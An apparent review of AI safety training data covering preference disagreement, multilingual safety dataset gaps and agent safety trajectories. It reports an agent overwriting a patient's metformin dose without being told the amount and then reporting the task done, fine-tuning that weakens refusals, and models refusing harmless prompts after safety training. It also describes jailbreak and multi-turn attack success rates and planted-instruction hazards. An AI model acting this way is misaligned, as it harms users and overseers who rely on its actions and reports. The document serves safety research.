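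Disagreement may reflect real differences between groups on some items and random choice on others, and one anonymous judgement per person isn't enough to distinguish the two. Suppose 80% of one group prefer answer A to answer B, and 20% of another group of the same size do. Overall, A wins half the time, so a Bradley–Terry model gives both answers the same reward. A model fitted only to the first group would score A about 1.4 points above B, and one fitted only to the second would score it about 1.4 points below. But A would also win half the time if everyone chose at random. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey work that treats disagreement as something a model should represent, and they warn that dividing people into smaller and smaller groups leaves too few in each for reliable estimates.

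Asking people the same question twice would separate the two cases. People with settled preferences would mostly repeat their choice, while people choosing at random would repeat it half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend making about 5% to 8% of each annotator's items repeats, which at the low end would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They say that judging an individual's reliability takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. The median Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, so 5% would be only three. Three repeats per person would be enough to estimate the noise in the dataset as a whole, but not to decide whose judgements to discard.

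The test also requires knowing which judgements came from the same person. PRISM and Community Alignment both record this, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference datasets do not reliably include rater IDs. Until someone measures the noise properly, keeping every judgement with its rater's ID seems safer than filtering, because a developer can remove raters later but can't recover a minority view missing from the dataset.

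### Who is still missing

PRISM recruited people in many countries, but only English speakers over 18 who had signed up for paid online studies. Community Alignment added four languages but recruited in only five countries, none of them in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia. It has no Arabic, Chinese or Spanish panel, and its Indian annotators worked in Hindi or English, which leaves out Indians who use neither.

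The balanced subsets match age, gender and ethnicity but not education or region within a country, although Meta's survey of 15,000 people accounted for both. A young graduate in Delhi and a young farm worker in Bihar could therefore fill the same place in the panel. People who have poor internet access or find reading difficult are also unlikely to spend hours comparing written answers, though they may increasingly use models by voice.

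The wider panels also judged few of the situations that safety datasets are meant to cover. By its builders' measure, only 0.06% of PRISM is toxic. DICES and PluriHarms focus on harm, but together they have fewer than 1,500 conversations and prompts, and their raters come only from the United States and India. Developers can now learn how people in Brazil and France differ over everyday advice, but these datasets contain almost nothing about how they would want a model to answer someone who is suicidal.

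## Safety data in Hausa, Swahili, French and Bengali

Safety datasets are mostly in English, and the imbalance seems to be getting worse. Yong and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 300 publications on language model safety. According to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the survey found a widening gap between English and other languages, even widely used ones, and poor documentation of which languages researchers had studied.

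Developers often cite multilingual safety datasets as evidence that a model is safe for people who don't write in English. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, an August 2026 audit by three researchers, examines that evidence. It covers 20 datasets and three languages: Hausa, spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger; Swahili, spoken across East Africa; and French.

### Why the auditors checked each language separately

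The auditors assessed each *language slice*, the part of a dataset that is in one language. The 20 datasets and one retest of an older dataset had 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. For each slice, the auditors recorded 31 details, such as who wrote the text, who checked it and whether anyone can download it.

A dataset's overall description can hide large differences between its slices. XTREMESPEECH, a hate speech dataset spanning four countries, has unusually thorough documentation, but the annotators of its Kenyan part agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.13). The paper behind TukaBench, a set of jailbreak prompts in African languages, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the auditors found only 300 in the release. NaijaOffens is described as having 17,150 annotated tweets, but its builders never released them. The auditors still count it among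 their 20 datasets. Only six of the 25 slices have a published measure of annotator agreement in that language.

The origin of the text also matters. *Native* text is written in the language from the start. *Translated* text comes from another language, usually English, and *transcreated* text is a translation that native speakers have adapted to their own culture. Suppose an English prompt asks for help forging a cheque. A Swahili translation would still be about cheques, but a transcreated version might ask for a fake mobile-money message instead. A Kenyan writing from scratch might describe a scam that the English author had never heard of.

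Hausa is less well served than a count of its native slices suggests. Five of its seven slices are native, compared with five of ten for Swahili and three of eight for French. But one of the five labels the sentiment of tweets and has no harm labels. Another consists of 14 test prompts that a single author wrote and no other native speaker reviewed. The other three all concern hateful or offensive language, and one of them, NaijaOffens, is unreleased.

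### Which harms have native data

The auditors sorted each dataset's own labels into six harm categories:

| Harm category | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Transcreated only | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native (incitement only) | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Transcreated only | Native |
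| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic only | Native | Translated only |

French and Swahili each have native data in four of the six categories, and Hausa has it in two. The French self-harm and sexual content comes from Aya Red-teaming, a set of roughly 900 French prompts with each harm labelled as global or local. Swahili has native misinformation data because researchers collected political tweets around an election. Nobody seems to have done the same for French, so coverage depends partly on what local researchers had reason to study, and partly on how much funding and text a language has.

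The most worrying gap is self-harm in Hausa. The auditors found no native, translated, transcreated or synthetic Hausa dataset with a self-harm label. A developer who wanted a model to respond well to a suicidal Hausa speaker would first have to collect or translate the material. People often talk about suicide indirectly, so a translation from English may miss the expressions a Hausa speaker would use.

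The auditors worked from labels and their definitions, so a broader category could still contain a few relevant prompts. They found datasets by following citations and running targeted searches, and think they probably missed some. Only one annotator assessed each slice. The team discussed doubtful cases but never measured how consistent their judgements were, which they also criticise the datasets for. Inconsistent judgements would most affect their ratings of how severe each gap is. It is easier to check whether a dataset has a self-harm label at all, and the auditors have published their records.

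### The same tweets under several names

According to the audit, all but one of the native Hausa and Swahili slices draw on Twitter, now X. Labelled tweets can help train a hate speech detector, but they are remarks to other people rather than requests to an assistant, and they lack the paired answers that DPO needs. The French data is more varied and includes Wikipedia discussion pages and text from across the web.

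Much of the Swahili material also reuses existing text with new labels. The Swahili part of AfriHate relabels tweets from three older collections, one about sentiment, one about election misinformation and one about hate speech in Kenya. Another dataset merges the same three collections into 101,014 items. A model could therefore be tested on text it had already seen in training, as with QHarm, the test set drawn from HH-RLHF.

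The auditors warn that counting the merged dataset as new would roughly quadruple the apparent amount of Swahili data. But by the audit's figures, the sentiment and misinformation collections together contain fewer than 10,000 Swahili items. Most of the 101,014 items presumably come from the Kenyan hate speech collection, which is not one of the 20 audited datasets. The merged dataset may therefore add more text to the audited total than the warning implies, though less than its size suggests.

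Re-labelling could help researchers find out how much people's judgments depend on the definition of harm, by letting them compare judgments of the same tweet under different definitions.

### One pipeline, two translation scores

The auditors' most direct comparison of Hausa and Swahili comes from *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built to test *guard models*, which check whether a conversation breaks a set of rules. The benchmark started with questions that experts in six African countries wrote in English. GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question, and two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules. Google Translate then translated the policies and conversations into African languages, and a GPT-based scoring method rated the translations out of 100.

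Native speakers of four languages checked 20 examples each, and the team used their judgements to set 70 as the lowest acceptable score. Swahili averaged 93.30 for policies and 96.99 for conversations. Hausa averaged 93.31 for conversations but only 66.37 for policies, which is below the minimum.

Abdullahi and colleagues removed every test example in which either the policy or the conversation scored too low, which cut the Hausa test set from 468 examples to 278 but left all 435 Swahili examples. The auditors are therefore only partly right that the team released the below-standard Hausa material anyway. The team did not score the training examples because of the cost. If the 1,656 Hausa training examples fail at the same rate as the test examples, about 670 of them are below the team's own standard.

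The comparison may also be less controlled than it looks, because the policies probably differed between languages. The benchmark lists Nigeria as the only country for Hausa and Kenya as the only one for Swahili. All three Nigerian languages averaged below 70 for policies, with Yoruba at 54 and Igbo at 43, while both Ghanaian languages, Akan and Ewe, scored about 95. Perhaps the Nigerian policies were harder to translate. The scoring method may also overlook errors in some languages. When the policy was in English, the guard models misjudged an average of 41% of Ewe conversations, compared with 19% for Swahili. Translating the same policies into all of the languages and having native speakers score a sample would help to separate these explanations.

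### Searching for Bengali harms in English datasets

Bengali has far more speakers than Hausa or Swahili, but published safety data covers some of its speakers' problems just as poorly. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) checked whether open English safety datasets include harms specific to Bangladesh by searching 12 of them, with 80,587 prompts in total, for 20 terms. The terms included *yaba* (pills containing methamphetamine and caffeine), *hundi* (an informal way of sending money abroad) and bKash (a mobile payment service that fraudsters often target).

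These search terms had one match, the word "dowry" in PKU-SafeRLHF, which was unrelated to Bangladesh. By contrast, "methamphetamine" appeared 290 times and "money laundering" 177 times.

A search like this shows only that particular words are missing from particular prompts. An English prompt might describe the same fraud without naming bKash, and a model could have learned the words from ordinary web text before any safety training. Several of the 12 datasets, including SORRY-Bench and JailbreakBench, are mainly for testing models, not training them.

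The country names are perhaps more informative than the scarcity of Bengali terms, which is not very surprising in English datasets. India appeared more than 40 times as often as Bangladesh (85 mentions to 2), although it has only about eight times as many people.

Islam and colleagues then tested 18 models on 879 prompts about 17 kinds of harm, each tied to a Bangladeshi law or documented source. A native speaker wrote 309 of the prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the other 570, which native speakers reviewed. The same model judged the answers. The table compares direct requests in English with two styles of Bengali:

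| Version of the request | Partly or fully harmful answers | Fully harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| Formal Bengali | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Casual Bengali mixed with English | 45.8% | 7.7% |

The models complied with formal Bengali requests more often than with English ones, but gave fully harmful answers to them less often. They were safest with casual Bengali. The missing vocabulary alone can't explain that pattern, because it was missing for both styles of Bengali. The English requests also concerned Bangladeshi harms, and half of them got at least partly harmful answers. Researchers could test how much the missing words matter by giving models pairs of requests that differ only in whether they use the local term or a common English one.

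The absolute rates of harmful or partly harmful answers are uncertain. Two people who labelled 300 of the answers had a kappa of only 0.59 on whether an answer was safe, and 0.29 when they used all four of the study's labels. The human-written prompts also drew harmful or partly harmful answers less often (47.6%) than the machine-written ones (56.9%). The overall rate was 50.0% with a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead of 53.6%, so the main result doesn't depend much on the choice of judge. The benchmark has no harmless prompts, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question about Bangladesh.

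### Are models still less safe in these languages?

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, including two of the best-known early tests, both from 2023. In one, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages (those with little training data), compared with less than 15% in widely used languages. In the other, Deng and colleagues found that the risk of harmful content was about three times as high in low-resource languages as in widely used ones.

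A more recent test suggests that translating a harmful request is now less likely to get a harmful answer. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Given 47 single translated requests, only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model was safest in English, but with so few prompts the differences between languages could be due to chance.

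Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with the 83% that Deng and colleagues recorded for an older model in Swahili. The improvement may be smaller than those figures suggest. Deng and colleagues tested both accidental harm and deliberate attacks, and a rate that high probably comes from the attacks, whereas the retest used plain translations.

Longer conversations were a different matter. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 harmful conversations from an existing English collection, translated them by machine and ran them on all seven models. They also had people hold conversations with the same aims, in their own words, with three of the models. The table gives the share that ended in a harmful answer:

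| Language | Prepared conversations | Conversations led by people |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Models were therefore much less safe in long conversations than with single requests, but no less safe in African languages than in English. The comparison is biased, because the collection contains only attacks that had already succeeded in English. Marx and Dunaiski had only one Swahili speaker and did not test Hausa. The best Hausa figures in the audit come from the 14 test prompts mentioned earlier, where the refusal rate was about 90% in English and 40% in Hausa.

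The auditors suggest that safety in long conversations lags because little data is available. Apart from the retest and a separate set of Kiswahili tests for agents, the only multi-turn safety conversations they found in Hausa or Swahili were UbuntuGuard's, which are synthetic. They describe this as a correspondence and don't claim to have proven a cause. The English results weaken the correspondence, because English has by far the most safety data and its conversations still went wrong at least as often as those in most of the other languages.

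### Missing data, poor translation or weak language skills?

Part of the difficulty is that a model can avoid giving a harmful answer for good or bad reasons. The rate of harmful answers is roughly a product of three things:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{understands}) \times P(\text{usable} \mid \text{complies})$$

Suppose a model understands every harmful request in English, complies with 15% of them and always writes a usable answer when it complies. It then gives usable answers to 15% of harmful requests. In another language, it might understand 60% of the requests, comply with half of those and write a usable answer 60% of the time when it complies, for a rate of 18%. The two rates are similar, but in the second language the model complies more than three times as often with requests it understands. Safety data mainly affects how often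 the model complies, while general ability affects how often it understands requests and writes usable answers. As the model's general ability in the second language improves, it will become more dangerous unless its safety training improves too. Poor translation of a test mostly reduces how many requests the model understands.

Translation quality affects the measurements. In the prepared conversations, models gave more nonsensical or irrelevant answers in isiZulu and isiXhosa, which Google Translate also handled worst. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower rates of harm in those languages to poor translation rather than better protection, noting that the rates rose by about 12 or 13 points when native speakers led the conversations. But the English rate rose by 15 points with no translation involved, so people's ability to adapt to the model's replies could explain the whole increase, and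 the groups of models also differed.

Translation can affect guard models too. On UbuntuGuard's English material, Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 98.5 out of 100, a measure that reflects both missed violations and false alarms. The score fell to 87.6 when only the conversations were in African languages, and to 76.5 when the policies were as well. This is consistent with the poor translation of the policies, although a model may also apply rules less reliably in a language it handles less well. But one specialised guard model did better when the policies and conversations were in the same language.

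There is some evidence that models recognise harmful requests in African languages without refusing them. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines models' internal activity in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of model and language, the refusal signal from harmful prompts was less than 10% as strong as in English. The paper argues that models understand the concepts but fail to connect them to refusal. The weak signal is good evidence that English safety training doesn't fully carry over. The evidence of understanding is less convincing, because it rests on models representing literal translations and locally adapted prompts similarly, which they could do while misunderstanding both.

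Other failures come from a lack of knowledge rather than a failure to refuse. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a case in Hausa in which a model recommended toxic local products as safe for people. More examples of refusals wouldn't have helped someone who sincerely asked about such a product.

Missing safety data is probably an important reason for the early failures, since the models understood the translated requests well enough to give harmful answers but refused most requests of the same kinds in English. Language seems to matter less for the newer failures in long conversations. None of these studies varies safety data, translation quality and general ability separately, so the size of each effect is unknown.

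### What happens when developers add data

New datasets are appearing quickly. *AfriGuard* and *How I Aligned Your Model*, both from October 2026, deal with refusals in African languages and with expanding multilingual safety training. Earlier, the Aya project collected harmful prompts from people in eight languages and tried ordinary fine-tuning and DPO with different proportions of safety examples.

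A more controlled experiment comes from Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They used models to generate more than 4,000 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They then applied DPO to two Llama 3.1 models whose tendency to refuse had already been removed. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers in the six languages with the fewest resources, which were Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian:

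| Training data | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only (2,889 pairs) | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| All languages except English (31,779 pairs) | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages (34,668 pairs) | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Training on English data alone prevented most of the unsafe answers. Adding the other languages reduced them much further in the larger model, with the rate in Slovenian falling from 19.8% to 1.5%, but the smaller model did worse with the full multilingual set than with English alone. The English set was only a twelfth the size of the multilingual one, so the larger model's improvement might come partly from having more examples of any kind.

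The team's single-language runs on the smaller model avoid that problem. The team trained the model on each language separately and tested it on all 12. For seven of the 11 languages other than English, the model gave fewer unsafe answers after training on English than after training on the test language itself. In Latvian, for example, 6.2% of answers were unsafe after training on English, compared with 8.1% after training on Latvian.

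This doesn't show that English data is enough. After English-only training, the smaller model was much less likely to answer German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian prompts in the same language. A refusal in English counts as safe, but it may be useless to someone who can't read English. All 12 languages also have much more training text than Hausa. The prompts are synthetic, so they may not include local harms like those in the Bengali study.

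Hsu and colleagues tested local harms more directly, with 400 prompts about problems such as Taiwanese scams and political abuse. Their guard model, trained on synthetic local examples checked by people, beat a leading general one by 0.17 in overall F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and by 0.66 for scams. It did slightly worse on English tests. But it was built on a model that had been trained on a lot of Taiwanese text, and Hsu and colleagues suspect that safety training can't supply cultural knowledge that the underlying model lacks. They compared two finished systems, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the safety data.

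Adding only harmful prompts can also make a model much less useful, as Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, found for Singlish, the form of English spoken informally in Singapore. They built prompts from local forum posts and used them to train a Southeast Asian version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Some methods could learn from both harmful and harmless prompts, but the team had the pairs for DPO only for the harmful ones. The results on 25,000 test prompts were:

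| Training method | Toxic answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| DPO, harmful prompts only | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO, both kinds of prompt | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

KTO is a method similar to DPO that can learn from single answers labelled good or bad. The abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of about 83%. Some of the remaining toxicity may be an error by the automatic classifier. The final model refused nearly all of the harmful prompts, so most of the answers classified as toxic must have been refusals.

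When the team also limited KTO to harmful prompts, the model refused 30.6% of harmless ones, so the problem wasn't specific to DPO. A Hausa dataset of only harmful requests and refusals could have the same effect. Developers would also need ordinary questions in Hausa with helpful answers, including questions that sound dangerous but aren't.

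## Safety data for agents that use tools

An *agent* is a model that takes many steps using tools, such as a browser, an email account or a file system. Published safety datasets still mainly consist of chat-style questions and instructions, which show what a model writes but not the actions it takes. A few research teams have started to publish records of agents using tools.

### What a chat record leaves out

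ToolEmu is a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates the tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reproduces a run in which the user says that a patient needs a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and asks the agent to update her record. The agent, Qwen 2.5 7B, first tries to change the record without reading it and gets an error. It then finds two earlier orders, for 500 mg twice a day on 15 February and for 1,000 mg twice a day on 20 February. It overwrites the later order with 1,500 mg twice a day, although nobody specified that dose, and reports that it has updated the dosage.

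A chat dataset would keep only the request and that last report, which is harmless to read. An annotator might prefer the report to an answer that asks what the new dose should be, because the work seems finished. To notice the problem, the annotator would need to see the tool call, which wrote a new number into the record, and the two earlier orders, neither of which contains that number. The earlier orders also show that someone had doubled the dose only days before, so the user may have meant a change that had already happened. In a chat, the user could ignore a bad answer, but here a pharmacy might act on the record before anyone noticed the mistake.

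| Field | Chat record | Agent record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's message | The user's message |
| Tools | None | The tools on offer, with their descriptions and inputs |
| Actions | None | An update, a search for documents and a second update, in order |
| Results | None | An error, the two earlier orders and a success message |
| State afterwards | None | An order for 1,500 mg in place of the old one |
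| Permissions | None | Missing here: whether this user may change the dose, and to what |
| Final answer | The report to the user | The report to the user |
| Judgement | Which of two answers is better | Scores for the whole run: 1 out of 3 for safety, 3 out of 3 for helpfulness |

Developers can still apply DPO to agent records by treating the whole sequence of actions and results, called a *trajectory*, as the answer. If the agent takes actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and the tools return results $o_1, \dots, o_T$, the probability of the trajectory $\tau$ is

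$$P_\pi(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}, o_{<t})\; P_{\text{tools}}(o_t \mid x, a_{\le t}, o_{<t})$$

The second factor doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels when DPO compares the model being trained with the reference model, leaving only the actions. But each preference applies to the entire sequence. If a rejected trajectory has five sensible steps and one reckless one, the record doesn't show which step caused the rejection, and training lowers the probability of all six.

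### Three public collections

In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset about users who want an agent to do something harmful. *AgentDoG 1.5* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) describes a larger dataset in which the danger can also come from the tools. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) released SATraj-OS, which records agents operating a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard.

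| | AgentAlign | AgentDoG 1.5 data | SATraj-OS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 18,749 items | 28,705 trajectories | 2,740 trajectories |
| Harm categories | 8, with 64 subcategories | 15 sources of risk, 21 ways to fail, 11 kinds of harm | 5 families of hazard, plus openly harmful requests |
| Synthetic share | At least 79% | All | About 97% |
| Language of the published examples | English | English | English |

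AgentAlign's eight categories are cybercrime, online fraud, self-harm, bias, misinformation, illicit trade, privacy and intellectual property. They resemble the categories of chat datasets. The metformin request fits none of them, because its user means no harm.

Zhang and colleagues based the requests on 240 short chains of abstract actions, such as searching for content, creating a video, uploading it and posting about it. A language model can turn this chain into a request to make and spread a deepfake, or into a harmless request that needs the same steps. Pairing requests this way keeps an agent from doing well on the data by refusing every request to upload a video. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals of the harmful requests, and Mistral Large carried out the harmless ones with simulated tools. Three people checked 100 of the instructions, and 93 got approval from at least two of them. Another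 4,010 items come from two existing collections of ordinary tool use.

For the AgentDoG data, a model wrote a harmless task. It then added a risk to the user's request, a tool's description, a tool call or a tool's response, and wrote a safe way to handle it. Where possible, the agent refuses only the dangerous part and finishes the rest. The harms include privacy leaks, financial loss, damage to computer systems, and physical and psychological harm.

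The team then used its judging model, also called AgentDoG 1.5, to discard about 4,000 of the original 32,787 trajectories. On the team's benchmark, versions of this model correctly classified between 60% and 78% of trajectories as safe or unsafe, so the dataset probably still contains some unsafe examples. The finer labels are even harder to check automatically. GPT-5.4 picked the right failure type for only 13.5% of the unsafe trajectories in the benchmark, and the best version of AgentDoG 1.5 did so for 27.5%. Some of the failure types may overlap, but either way an auditor can't yet rely on a model to count them.

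SATraj-OS has 2,199 trajectories of ordinary tasks, 460 in which the agent avoids a hazard and still finishes the task, and 81 refusals. The hazards are deceptive pop-ups, on-screen text with unauthorised instructions, phishing pages, stray login details and malicious notes in files. Someone else has set a trap in each case, so this dataset is also of little help with a request like the one for metformin.

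The 81 refusals are only 3% of the trajectories but had a large effect. Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the full dataset and tested it on OS-BLIND, a benchmark in which ordinary instructions lead to harm. The agent avoided the harm in 66.3% of cases, compared with 13.0% when the team left out the refusals. A rare category can evidently matter a great deal if nothing else in the data teaches the same behaviour. When the team replaced the 460 safe continuations with more refusals, the agent avoided harm about as often (66.7%) but completed only 43.2% of ordinary tasks on another benchmark, down from 49.7%. On OS-BLIND, harm also counts as avoided when the agent is too incompetent to cause it, so the avoidance rates may overstate the agent's safety.

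None of the three teams presents its data as multilingual. An international joint testing exercise by government AI safety institutes has 156 agent tasks per language, and its Swahili part is the source of the agent tests that the audit of Hausa, Swahili and French data found. With 156 tasks, a measured failure rate of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the exercise could reveal a large weakness in Swahili but might miss a small one. Developers could train on these tasks only if they wrote the correct trajectories themselves. This seems like an important gap, given how often models already fail in long conversations in low-resource languages.

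### Does chat safety carry over to actions?

Safety training for chat seems to carry over poorly to agents that use tools. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused roughly 90% or more of the harmful requests in AdvBench, the 2023 chat dataset, but only 18% and 9% of those in AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks for agents. The two datasets also differ in wording and subject, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop is due to tool use. The software around the model also makes some difference. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CLAWSAFETY* that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded between 40.0% and 48.6% of the time, depending on the agent framework.

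Plaut looked mainly at legitimate requests that carry a risk. All 19 open-weight models scored poorly on safety in ToolEmu. Their average scores from one of the two judges were between 1.2 and 1.8 out of 3. GPT-5 scored 2.6. The open-weight models tended to act at the first opportunity instead of looking for more information.

Plaut then used DPO to train four of these models for safety. The open models produced too few safe trajectories for the training pairs, so Plaut added some from OpenAI's models. After this training, the Qwen model that had guessed the metformin dose asked the user for it.

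A second round of training, for helpfulness alone, might have undone this. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

where $S$ is the average safety score after each kind of training. A value of 0 means that the second round erased the gain, and 1 means that it did no damage. The average was 0.84. Earlier studies of chat models had found safety training much more fragile, and even harmless fine-tuning could weaken refusals. Plaut ran no chat experiments and doesn't see a contradiction, because the earlier studies counted refusals of harmful requests, while most ToolEmu requests deserve an answer. It is also possible that the helpfulness training was simply too weak to change much.

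Across all the training runs, models that became safer became proportionally less helpful. This happened even though the data included trajectories that were both safe and helpful, such as those where the agent looked up missing facts before acting.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, studied the reverse problem, in which training on harmless agent tasks weakens the safety that a model already has. They fine-tuned models on ordinary web or coding tasks and then gave them harmful ones. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning:

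| Test and model | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Web, Llama 3.1 8B | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Web, GLM-4 9B | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Web, Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Code, Llama 3.1 8B | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| Code, GLM-4 9B | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Code, Qwen 2.5 7B | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| Code, GPT-4o mini | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Code, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

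Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, and refusals fell in six of the eight comparisons. GLM-4's small rise in refusals on the web tasks means little, since the percentages fit a test of 63 tasks, and the rise would then be a single extra refusal. Qwen also refused more often on the web tasks, but it completed four times as many harmful ones, presumably because it had become better at using websites. Better tool use probably also explains part of the increase in harm for the other models, so the first column overstates how much their willingness changed.

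### What training on AgentAlign costs

If ordinary agent data weakens safety, developers have a reason to add agent safety data. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested this by training Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign. They measured safety with AgentHarm and with SODA, their own benchmark of 400 harmful requests, and usefulness with BFCL and API-Bank, two tests of whether an agent uses tools correctly:

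| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour at the start of a session, SODA | 44.1% | 91.4% |
| Safe behaviour at the start of a session, AgentHarm | 60.8% | 100% |
| Correct tool use over several turns, BFCL | 64.0% | 17.0% |
| Correct tool calls, API-Bank | 85.6% | 64.8% |

The trained model was much safer, but it could no longer do most of the multi-turn tasks it had managed before. Zhang and colleagues reported little or no such loss. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the average score on harmless tasks rose from 53% to 64%. But their scores came from the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, and Sun and colleagues argue that their own tests are harder and more realistic. One of these, BFCL, checks whether the agent has left the simulated environment in exactly the right state. The two teams also used different models and training methods, which may explain some of the difference.

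Sun and colleagues blame excessive caution, since the model largely stopped calling tools, but that may not be the whole explanation. In an experiment in *AgentDoG 1.5*, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on harmless tool use alone cut its success on ordinary tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 77% to 36%. Adding the 28,705 safety trajectories raised it to 43%. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, success fell from 49% to 25% with the harmless data alone and to 6% with both. Evidently, either kind of data can reduce success on ordinary tasks. Training Qwen3-4B on only the harmless part of AgentAlign and testing it on BFCL would show how much of the loss comes from the refusals.

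An agent's safety also depends on when the harmful request arrives. Across seven models without this extra training, safety on SODA was 9 to 52 percentage points higher when the agent had first completed 20 ordinary tasks. The usual agent safety benchmarks present the harmful request first, so they may underestimate how safe these models are later in a session. The model trained on AgentAlign became less safe after the 20 tasks, falling from 91.4% to 86.2%, though it was still safer than the original model, which scored 72.5% at that point. Perhaps it had learned to refuse mainly at the start of a conversation, where AgentAlign's harmful requests appear.

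### What the user has authorised

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that no amount of refusal data can make agents safe. Their argument has five steps:

1. When a chatbot causes harm, the harm is in its text. Instructions for a crime are dangerous whoever asked for them, so a model can learn from labelled examples which texts to withhold.
2. When an agent causes harm, the harm depends on what the user authorised. Deleting an account is routine if its owner asked for it and serious if nobody did.
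3. The text that the model reads doesn't show what the user authorised. Nor does it show whether an instruction came from the user or from someone who planted it in a web page.
4. A model can't learn to detect something that its input doesn't contain. It will learn surface features that happen to go with the labels, such as alarming words.
5. More refusal data therefore can't solve the problem. Developers should instead enforce permissions outside the model, with a program that checks each tool call before it runs.

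In their notation, $A$ is the authority the user granted, $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses, and the action stays within bounds if $\mathrm{auth}(a) \subseteq A$. The fourth step is sound if $A$ is missing. Suppose a dataset has 100 identical requests to delete an account, of which users authorised 70. A model given only the requests has to treat them all alike, so it will be wrong at least 30% of the time, and adding 100,000 more examples of the same kind wouldn't lower that minimum.

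Li and Zhao also cite an experiment in which a model trained to reject planted instructions went ahead with 78% of attacks that presented deleting an account as routine testing, although the original model refused. In another study they cite, which involved no attacker, agents used no more authority than the task needed in fewer than 15% of requests. These results fit the claim that models learn surface features, but they don't show that better data would fail.

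The third step is the weakest, because a dataset builder can add the information about authority that many records, including the metformin one, lack. The preferred action would be to enter the dose in a version of the request with a doctor's signed order for 1,500 mg, to decline in a version with a rule that this user may not change doses, and to ask in a version with neither. The reward would then depend on $A$ as well as on the request and the action, so identical requests would no longer need identical treatment.

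The third version is the best reply to Li and Zhao because an agent can ask without knowing what the user authorised. It only has to notice that it doesn't know, which it can often do from the text. Plaut's results show that training can teach this, at least in simple cases. Li and Zhao list as an open problem how much authority a model can infer and how much someone has to declare.

Public training data makes little use of this option so far. In AgentAlign, the agent either carries out a request or refuses it, and users never add information along the way. One of the AgentDoG team's test sets records approvals and has a label for agents that bypass them, but it has only 500 trajectories. Kang and colleagues mention an earlier method that trains agents to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions.

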